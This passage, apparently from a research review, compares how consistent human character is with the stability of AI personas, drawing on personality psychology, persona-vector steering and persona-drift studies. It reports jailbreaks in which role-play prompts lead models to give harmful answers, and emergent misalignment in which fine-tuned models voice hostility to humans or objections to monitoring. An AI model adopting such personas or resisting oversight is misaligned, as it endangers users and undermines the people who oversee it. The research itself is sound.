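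These findings fit together because averaging cancels out much of the variation. If single occasions correlate at *c*, the expected correlation between two averages of *n* occasions is

nc / [1 + (n − 1)c]

With a consistency of only 0.2 and 35 reports in each average (five a day for a week), this is 7 / 7.8, or about 0.90. So there can be a very definite answer to how talkative someone is in general even when there is hardly any answer to how talkative they will be at four o'clock this afternoon. Humans will therefore seem surprisingly indefinite to people who think of character as a guide to each single act, but not to people who think of it as a long-run tendency.

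Fleeson also found that how much a person varies is itself a stable characteristic. Church and colleagues found the same for self-ratings in all seven countries where they held a second session. How much students' ratings varied between roles correlated at 0.66 to 0.80 over a month.

Similar research outside the West is scarcer. Oishi, Diener and colleagues (2004), in *Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective Experiences Across Cultures*, signalled people in Japan, India and the United States at random moments for a week and had them record their mood and what they were doing. People who were more cheerful than others in one kind of situation tended to be more cheerful in other kinds too. The average correlation between situations was 0.52 for pleasant moods and 0.51 for unpleasant ones, and the correlations were similar in all three countries.

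In these results, a person's rank in cheerfulness stays the same across situations. Everyone may be happier with friends than at work, but cheerful people are still more cheerful than others in both settings. The Japanese results are especially relevant because Japanese students had the most variable self-descriptions in the study by Church and colleagues. However, mood is only one part of character, and the results cover only a week.

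*Cultural Differences in the Personality Triad*, a much larger project by Kuper, Gardiner and colleagues, covered more kinds of behaviour. Its 15,221 participants, mostly students, came from 61 countries and one further region. They rated their own traits, described one situation from the previous day, and reported how assertive, enthusiastic and self-critical they had been in it. Traits predicted behaviour in much the same way around the world, with some variation between countries. Country-level collectivism had little consistent effect on the links between traits and behaviour, and the links between situations and behaviour tended to be weaker in collectivist countries. These results don't fit the idea that collectivist cultures make people's behaviour depend less on their traits and more on the situation.

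Each participant in that project reported only one situation, so the researchers couldn't calculate anyone's consistency or repeatability. Participants also rated their own traits and reported their own behaviour, and a person who likes to appear assertive might exaggerate both. The results show that people's general views of themselves correlate with what they say they did the day before, about as strongly in Asia as elsewhere.

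### Character without a context-free self-concept

A dog can be reliably timid with strangers and bold with other dogs, although it presumably has no beliefs about its own traits. If so, a stable disposition doesn't require a self-concept, let alone a context-free one. A defender of premise 2 could reply that human character is different because people act on their views of themselves. That makes it an empirical question whether people with more context-free self-concepts behave more consistently.

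Mischel and Shoda describe one direct test of whether people who see themselves as consistent behave more consistently. Researchers at Carleton College repeatedly observed how conscientious 63 students were in the classroom, the dormitory, the library and other places. Students who saw themselves as consistently conscientious or consistently unconscientious were not significantly more consistent across situations than those who thought they varied.

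But the students who saw themselves as consistent did have much more stable if–then profiles, which correlated at nearly 0.5 over the semester, while the other students' profiles hardly correlated at all. This is probably the best evidence for premise 2, since the students who saw themselves as variable really did have less settled behaviour. It comes from one trait and two fairly small groups at one American college, and the direction of influence is unclear. People with unstable behaviour may notice it, in which case their self-concept reflects the indefiniteness without causing it.

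A larger dataset allows a broader test. Kuper and colleagues included a questionnaire by Vignoles and colleagues about whether people see themselves as the same in different social settings, and averaged the answers for each country. If a context-free self-concept made character more definite, traits should predict behaviour better in countries where people see themselves as consistent. The country's average significantly changed how well a trait predicted behaviour in only one of 18 combinations of trait and behaviour, about what chance would produce. No estimated effect exceeded 0.025 on a standardised scale. However, country averages can hide differences between individuals, and each person still described only one situation.

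Premise 2 also assumes that people with a context-dependent self-concept lack a general one, which the cultural evidence doesn't show. A person can have both. When Japanese students rated themselves in general, without any role in mind, their ratings a month apart correlated at 0.66. That is lower than the American figure of 0.82, but much higher than it would be if they had no general self-concept.

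The brain findings don't support premise 2 either. Patterns in the mPFC vary with how important an attribute is to someone's identity, but not detectably with how well it describes them. So even a large change in those patterns between contexts might mean only that different attributes had become important to the person, while their dispositions stayed the same.

### Self-concept as a part of character

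A better way to defend the argument is to deny that self-concept and character are separate. Suppose a man finds a wallet and returns it because he thinks of himself as an honest person. His belief about himself helps make him act honestly. If he stopped believing it, or believed it only among friends, he might keep the next wallet. On this view, a change in self-concept can be a change in character, so evidence about one can be evidence about the other.

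Mischel and Shoda's theory gives this reply some support. They treat personality as a system of beliefs, feelings, goals and skills that situations activate to different degrees, and the system includes how people think about themselves. If they are right, a lasting change in how someone sees herself should sometimes change what she does.

People also protect their self-concepts. Chen, English and Peng, in *Self-verification and contextualized self-views*, asked participants to judge feedback about how they behave in a particular situation. The more dialectically participants thought about themselves, the more their judgements favoured feedback that confirmed a negative view they already held of themselves in that situation. A woman who believes she is awkward at parties may therefore discount evidence that she isn't, and go on being awkward.

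This shows that self-concept and character are harder to separate than their definitions suggest, but the argument still fails. If a context-bound self-concept helps to make up someone's character, that character should be context-bound too, but it can be as definite as any other. It might also be stable, because research by Chen, English and Peng suggests that people who see themselves differently in different situations defend each of those views. A self-concept would make character indefinite only if it were unstable within situations, and the eight-country data show only small differences in that kind of instability.

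The self-concept is also just one part of the system. A man can come to see himself as patient after reading a book about patience and still shout at his children, because his temperament, habits and skills haven't changed. Most of what other people mean by his character depends on those. The self-concept presumably matters more for some traits than for others, contributing little to being easily startled and a great deal to being proud.

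Premise 2 is most plausible for integrity. Part of having integrity is holding oneself to the same principles everywhere, and it is hard to see how a person could do that without thinking of herself as someone who has those principles everywhere. If she thinks of herself as honest at home and flexible in business, her profile may be stable, but she lacks something that a person of integrity has. Someone could reasonably say that her character is less unified.

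Seeing oneself through relationships doesn't imply weaker integrity. A person can be formal with his grandfather and silly with his sister but refuse to lie to either, perhaps because he sees himself as a good grandson and a good brother. To test whether context-dependent self-concepts weaken integrity, researchers would have to give the same people chances to cheat in several settings, on several occasions, and compare their behaviour with how they see themselves in each setting. Most of the cross-cultural studies use trait adjectives that are poorly suited to this, because someone can be talkative in one place and quiet in another without breaking any principle.

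## Human character and AI personas compared

Some people who say that human character is more definite than an AI persona mean that a person has a core that stays the same in every context, while a persona depends entirely on its context. Others mean only that a person's dispositions vary less than a persona's would over the same range of situations. The evidence from culture and everyday behaviour counts against a context-free core, because people act differently in different company and, in some cultures, describe themselves differently too. It doesn't rule out the weaker claim that people vary less. To test that claim, researchers would have to measure people and personas in the same way, which they mostly haven't done so far.

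### Who holds the claim and who disputes it

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, used the game of twenty questions to make the best-known case that personas are indefinite. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot told to think of an object doesn't settle on one, they argue, and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues think character works the same way. Many characters fit the conversation so far and the model has not settled on one, so it resembles an improviser more than an actor who has studied a part.

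This argument is dated in some respects. It concerns base models, trained only to predict text, and leaves out the later training that gives commercial assistants their usual manner. Shanahan and colleagues also point out that a chatbot could write the object down in hidden notes. Many current models reason in hidden text before they reply, so they can commit to an object if the software keeps that text for the next turn.

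The analogy between a chatbot's character and a secret object is also weaker than it looks, because character is a set of dispositions rather than one arbitrary fact. A chatbot might name a hammer in one reply and a teapot in the regenerated one, and be equally polite both times. To show that its character is unsettled, one would have to find that it differed across regenerated replies.

The blogger Nostalgebraist gives another reason for doubt, which *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises. On this view, the assistant is an unfinished fictional character. Developers ask for a helpful assistant, and the model fills in the rest with patterns from texts about very different kinds of assistants. Some questions about the character may then have no answer, just as there is no answer to what Hamlet liked for breakfast. Developers can leave fewer gaps by describing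 the character in more detail, as Anthropic has done in a document it calls Claude's constitution.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, agree that the assistant is a character that a model simulates, but think it is definite enough to reason about. On their account, a model learns to simulate many characters as it learns to predict text in pretraining, and post-training then selects and refines one of them. Someone who knows that character's traits can predict how the assistant will act in a new situation. Marks and colleagues admit the simulation sometimes breaks down. When a user asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its hidden reasoning that the sum was correct, replied that it wasn't, and then corrected itself.

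In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) reserve the word "persona" for stable profiles of beliefs, values and traits that observers can recognise across conversations. Their clearest examples are the helpful assistant and an "evil" persona that appears after some kinds of faulty training. They regard other characters a model can play, such as Charles Darwin, as shallower roles. But they say the evidence for sharp boundaries between personas is only partial.

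Some of this disagreement is about which subject has the character. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a "quasi-agent" tied to a thread of conversation. Beckmann and Butlin also consider the view that a new mind begins whenever the persona changes partway through. That view makes personas stable almost by definition, since any big change of character counts as a new subject. People would look just as stable if we counted a man at work and the same man at home as two people. So researchers have to decide what the subject is before they measure its stability. The closest counterpart to one person across many situations is one model's default assistant across many conversations.

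### How a persona direction works

For each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model reads or writes, the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, at every layer of its network. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A persona direction is a direction in that space along which a trait or role varies.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues set out the usual method in a 2025 paper, *Persona Vectors*. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted it. They prompt a model to show a trait, such as rudeness, and then to show its opposite. Another model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard replies that miss the threshold on either. They average the activations over the remaining replies of each kind and subtract:

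persona direction v = mean activations when the trait is displayed − mean activations when it is not

To steer the model, they add a multiple of this direction to its activations while it writes:

new activations = old activations + c × μ × v / ‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of *v*, μ is the typical length of the activations at that layer, and *c* sets the strength. For an invented example in three dimensions, suppose the averages are (3, 1, 2) with the trait and (0, 1, −2) without it. Then *v* is (3, 0, 4), with length 5. If μ is 10 and *c* is 0.2, steering adds (1.2, 0, 1.6) to the activations. A negative *c* pushes the model away from the trait.

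Beckmann and Butlin report that Chen, Arditi and colleagues found directions for seven traits in two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The traits were evil, sycophancy (flattering agreement), a tendency to make things up, optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. The researchers used the directions to predict and control the personality changes that further training produced. According to Marks and colleagues, prompts move a model along the same directions.

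Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four trait directions through the training of an open model, OLMo-3-7B. They could extract a working direction for some traits after only 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and directions from early in pretraining still steered the finished assistant. Humour took much longer to develop. The dimensions along which a persona can vary therefore seem to settle early, at least in outline, but they don't keep the assistant at a fixed point along them.

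Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for that place. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost. With five versions of the instructions for each role, that made 1,200 replies per role. The average activations for the roles differed mainly along a few dimensions: between 4 and 19, depending on the model, accounted for 70 per cent of the variation. The most important dimension ran from fantastical characters to professional ones, with the default assistant close to the professional end. The researchers then defined an Assistant Axis:

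Assistant Axis = mean activations as the default assistant − mean activations across the other roles

Steering the models away from the assistant persona made them more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

### Why a persona direction is different from an mPFC contrast

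A persona direction resembles an mPFC contrast because both come from subtracting one average from another. But researchers can add a persona direction back into the model and see how this affects its behaviour.

They can also use one to prevent a change. Lu and colleagues set a minimum for how far the activations lie towards the assistant end of the axis. If the minimum is 5, a value of 7 stays as it is and a value of 3 goes up to 5. They tested this on jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules) that told the model to play a character likely to comply. The method cut harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent without lowering performance on four tests of ability.

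In a subtler intervention on Qwen, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the model had come to describe itself as conscious and edited the stored activations from its earlier replies, leaving the text unchanged. When they asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten runs with the original activations and a language model in all ten runs with the edited ones. They describe the experiment as preliminary, but it suggests that a persona persists partly because the model draws on its own earlier activations.

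Nobody seems to have done anything comparable with the self-minus-mother contrast. That contrast is a correlation between brain activity and the type of question people answer when they judge adjectives in a scanner. It doesn't show that changing someone's mPFC activity would change how they treat their mother or how honest they are. Brain damage comes closest to such an experiment, but the case of J.S., the patient who had lost some knowledge of his own traits, was about self-knowledge and not conduct.

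Researchers can steer personas, but this does not show that personas are less definite than human characters. Alcohol and head injuries change people's behaviour too, and if neuroscientists could adjust neurons as precisely as researchers adjust a model's activations, they could presumably make a patient teacher impatient. Steering helps researchers find what controls a character, but to find out how stable the character is, they have to vary the situation without altering the activations.

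Persona directions also have limits as measuring tools. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a model encodes a trait such as assertiveness differently depending on its current persona. A direction extracted from the default assistant may therefore measure the trait less accurately after the persona changes, which is when researchers most need it.

Language models also allow a more direct version of the self–mother comparison, because researchers can change the overlap between self and other and then check whether behaviour changes. In self–other overlap training, they give a model pairs of prompts that differ in whether they concern the model itself or someone else. They measure the distance between the two sets of activations and train the model to reduce it, hoping this will make the model less inclined to deceive people.

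A small distance doesn't necessarily mean that the model confuses itself with someone else. Marks and colleagues report that models represent the assistant's traits in the same way as those of characters in their training texts, much as a person's brain might use one representation of honesty for both themselves and their mother. The distance also doesn't measure how consistently honest the model is.

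### The default assistant and a person's usual conduct

Lu and colleagues tested how the default assistant behaves over a conversation by having other AI models play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four kinds of topic. The models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis during coding and writing help. They moved well away from it when the user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature, although nobody had told them to take on another role. In a separate test, models that were further from the assistant end in their first reply tended to comply more often with a harmful request in the next one (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52).

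A model that drifts when users ask about its inner life but not when they ask about code could still have a stable profile, because it has an if–then pattern like those of the children at the summer camp. The pattern appeared in all three models, whichever AI played the user. But these results were averages over many conversations, and averages can look orderly even if individual conversations vary widely.

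Lu and colleagues think a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the latest message, and much less on its previous position. The content of the message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in position, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. If they are right, drift should reverse as soon as the user returns to an ordinary request.

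Another explanation, however, is that the messages in a philosophical conversation are all philosophical, so the latest one also reveals what the earlier ones were about. If only the latest message mattered, and it were unrelated to the one before, it should have predicted about half as large a share of the movements as of the positions, which is well over 10 per cent. A better test would switch topics halfway through the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Ududec and colleagues in which a model that had slid into the evil persona was hard to bring back, so some changes may be harder to reverse than others.

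People also vary a great deal from moment to moment. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) draws on Fleeson's work to estimate that stable differences between people account for only 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in how they express their traits. The default assistant doesn't have to be the same in every conversation to be as consistent as a person.

*PTCBENCH* (2026) comes closest to applying one test to both humans and AI personas. It measures how models' trait scores change when a prompt places them in a particular location, and compares this with published findings on how people change between places. Ordinary models changed less than people did, while systems built to work as agents changed more, and less predictably. The comparison is rough because the people were actually in different places, while the models were only prompted as if they were. Still, it does not support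 the idea that a default persona changes more than a person does between ordinary settings.

Some evidence also points to if–then patterns inside models. *Beyond Static Personas* looked at the parts of a network most associated with personality and found that questions about similar situations produced similar activity there. But questions on the same topic share a lot of vocabulary, which might explain some of the similarity.

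### A prompted role and acting

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5.1, keep to a role. They told each model to be a person with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, or gave it no role. The model wrote about a working day and filled in a questionnaire about itself. Three AI raters, which were not told the model's role, then scored the story. The questionnaire and the story were both scored from 0 to 36.

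| Role | Average self-report | Average observer rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 2.2 |
| Low symptoms | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Moderate symptoms | 18.5 | 15.6 |
| High symptoms | 29.0 | 20.0 |

Over 3,473 separate conversations, the assigned role explained about 90 per cent of the variation in both scores, compared with 20 to 40 per cent for people. This does not necessarily mean that personas are far more definite than humans, because the researchers chose very different roles, which pushes the percentage up, and gave every model the same task each time. Fleeson's participants were going about their lives without assigned roles.

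The wording of the instructions explained less than 1 per cent of the variation overall, but it had a large effect for the moderate role. The average self-report for that role was 21.1 when the instructions described the symptoms in words and 15.1 when they gave ratings on a numerical scale. For the high role, the difference was about two points in the other direction, so the effects partly cancelled out.

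The models' behaviour also matched their assigned roles less as a conversation went on. In a second experiment, they talked with a neutral partner for 18 turns. Between turns 6 and 18, their self-reports hardly changed, but observer ratings fell by 3.5 points for the high role and 2.4 for the moderate one. In the high role, GPT 5.1's rating fell by 5.5 points and Claude's by 1.6. So for personas, too, self-description is a poor substitute for a record of behaviour.

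*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes one proposed cause of this fading, that the original instructions carry less weight as the conversation grows. Using a measure from personality psychology, *Stick to your Role!* (2024) similarly found that the ranking of characters simulated by an older model, Mixtral-8x7B, became less stable as conversations grew longer.

Roles can fade in humans too, as when a tired actor slips back into his own accent. What a role leaves unchanged matters more than whether it fades. An actor who plays a murderer doesn't hurt the rest of the cast, and Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that many prompted roles are shallow in the same way. A model that plays a historical figure mostly keeps its own internal representations of what is true, and a helpful assistant that plays Voldemort still refuses harmful requests.

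Jailbreaks show that a role can affect a model much more deeply. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the three models gave harmful replies to between 0.5 and 4.5 per cent of dangerous questions without a jailbreak, and to between 65 and 89 per cent when a prompt gave them a suitable character. Few actors would give the audience real instructions for a crime because they were playing a criminal. This is some of the best evidence that personas are less definite than people, although the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist better. The change is easy to reverse, since a new conversation without the prompt starts from the default assistant.

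### Retraining and acculturation

Retraining can change a persona more deeply than a prompt can, sometimes in unintended ways. Marks and colleagues, and Beckmann and Butlin, discuss emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes behaviour in many unrelated ones. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Its answers to questions unrelated to programming then included hostility to humans and violent advice. In another experiment, Chua and colleagues trained a model on 600 short answers containing first-person claims to be conscious. Its later answers expressed objections to monitoring and a desire for more autonomy.

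Research on migration has found nothing comparable. The Chinese students at Brandeis had quite stable self-construal scores over 16 months. Those scores don't measure conduct, but a few hundred sentences would presumably not turn a kind student into a cruel one.

How much a persona changes also depends on what the training implies about the character. Training a model on insecure code can make it broadly hostile, but this doesn't happen when the prompts in the training examples openly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to how a child praised for real bullying learns to be a bully, while a child who plays a bully in a school play learns to act. People may similarly infer their own character from what they do, but they have a lifetime of other conduct to weigh against any new behavior.

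AI personas are easier to change than human character, and the changes are easier to reverse. Developers can undo retraining completely if they have kept a copy of the old model, and they can suppress the new behaviour by steering against the relevant direction. Nobody can restore an immigrant to the person she was before she left home.

A developer's ability to retrain a model shows that its persona is replaceable, which is different from being indefinite. The model that users talk to doesn't become less consistent because its developer could train a different one. Retraining bears on definiteness only if the same subject is supposed to survive it, as a person survives a move abroad. If each version is a separate subject, each could have a fully settled character.

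### A short prompt and cultural priming

At first glance, prompts change self-descriptions far more than cultural primes do. In Chiao and colleagues' priming experiment, students described themselves in much the same way after either writing exercise. In the ADHD experiment, a few lines of text raised the models' average self-report score from 1.2 to 29.0.

However, those lines were an instruction, unlike a prime. A person's answers could change just as much if an experimenter asked her to fill in a questionnaire as someone with severe ADHD would. The proper counterpart to priming is text that might affect a model's persona without asking for any change.

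Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied text of this kind in *ContextEcho*. They collected 57 long sessions, mostly of people programming with an AI agent. They copied the conversations at various points and asked the AI an unrelated question in the copy, such as what its favourite programming language was. This left the original session undisturbed, which is impossible with a human participant. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. The filler served as a neutral control, as neutral images would have in the priming experiments, which lacked them.

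An AI judge scored each reply from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like an assistant). The drift gap was

average score after filler − average score after the real session

In the main comparison, researchers gave 23 models the same session and asked them five questions about themselves as programmers. The average gap ranged from −0.15 to 0.83, and 17 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Drift often appeared by the earliest point tested and didn't steadily increase. A broader set of 25 questions produced smaller gaps on most models.

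These models changed more than the primed students did, but it isn't obvious that their character changed. A reply such as "I don't have preferences" counted as fully assistant-like, and a reply that chose Python counted as drifted. A person who is reserved with strangers but frank after a long day's work with someone would also drift on this scale. Ding and colleagues say they measured a change in response style and don't assume that any underlying persona changed. Text from unrelated sessions had a comparable effect, which also suggests a general shift in manner.

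After the drift, one short exchange with a reminder of the assistant's identity and an example of the desired kind of reply restored the usual style in nearly all the models tested. Control exchanges suggested that much of this effect may have come from the interruption itself. Priming effects are probably temporary as well.

### A test for both

Researchers could settle the claim of degree using the consistency and repeatability measures for human behaviour, and *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) already recommends designing tests of models around if–then patterns. Researchers could have people and default assistants hold text conversations with the same kinds of partner, such as one who asks for practical help, one who is upset and one who is insulting. Each subject would meet each kind several times. Raters who didn't know which subjects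 were human would score traits such as patience and honesty.

The scores should come from behaviour, because self-reports are even less reliable for models than for people. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models' self-reports diverge from their behaviour. In the ADHD experiment, for example, models with no assigned role gave themselves an average of 14.7 for symptoms that observers rated at 2.2.

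*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that models' questionnaire answers clustered more tightly than people's on most of the main personality traits. This clustering would make the ratios low even if each model hardly changed, as in the village where everyone is honest, so researchers should also compare the residuals on the same scale.

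Memory makes the comparison harder, because a model can meet the same upset partner fifty times with no record of the earlier meetings, while a person will remember them and may get bored or try to be consistent. Giving the models a record of their past conversations would make the test fairer. It would also show whether some of people's consistency comes from remembering what they did last time.

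The result would depend heavily on which situations the researchers included. In ordinary requests for help, a default assistant might well vary less than a person, whose behavior can change after a bad night or an argument at home. The difference would probably reverse if some conversation partners told the subject to become somebody else, since most people would refuse or only pretend. Jailbreaks suggest that models more often really take on the new character. If current assistants kept their values under that pressure as well as people do, the claim of degree would lose its best support.
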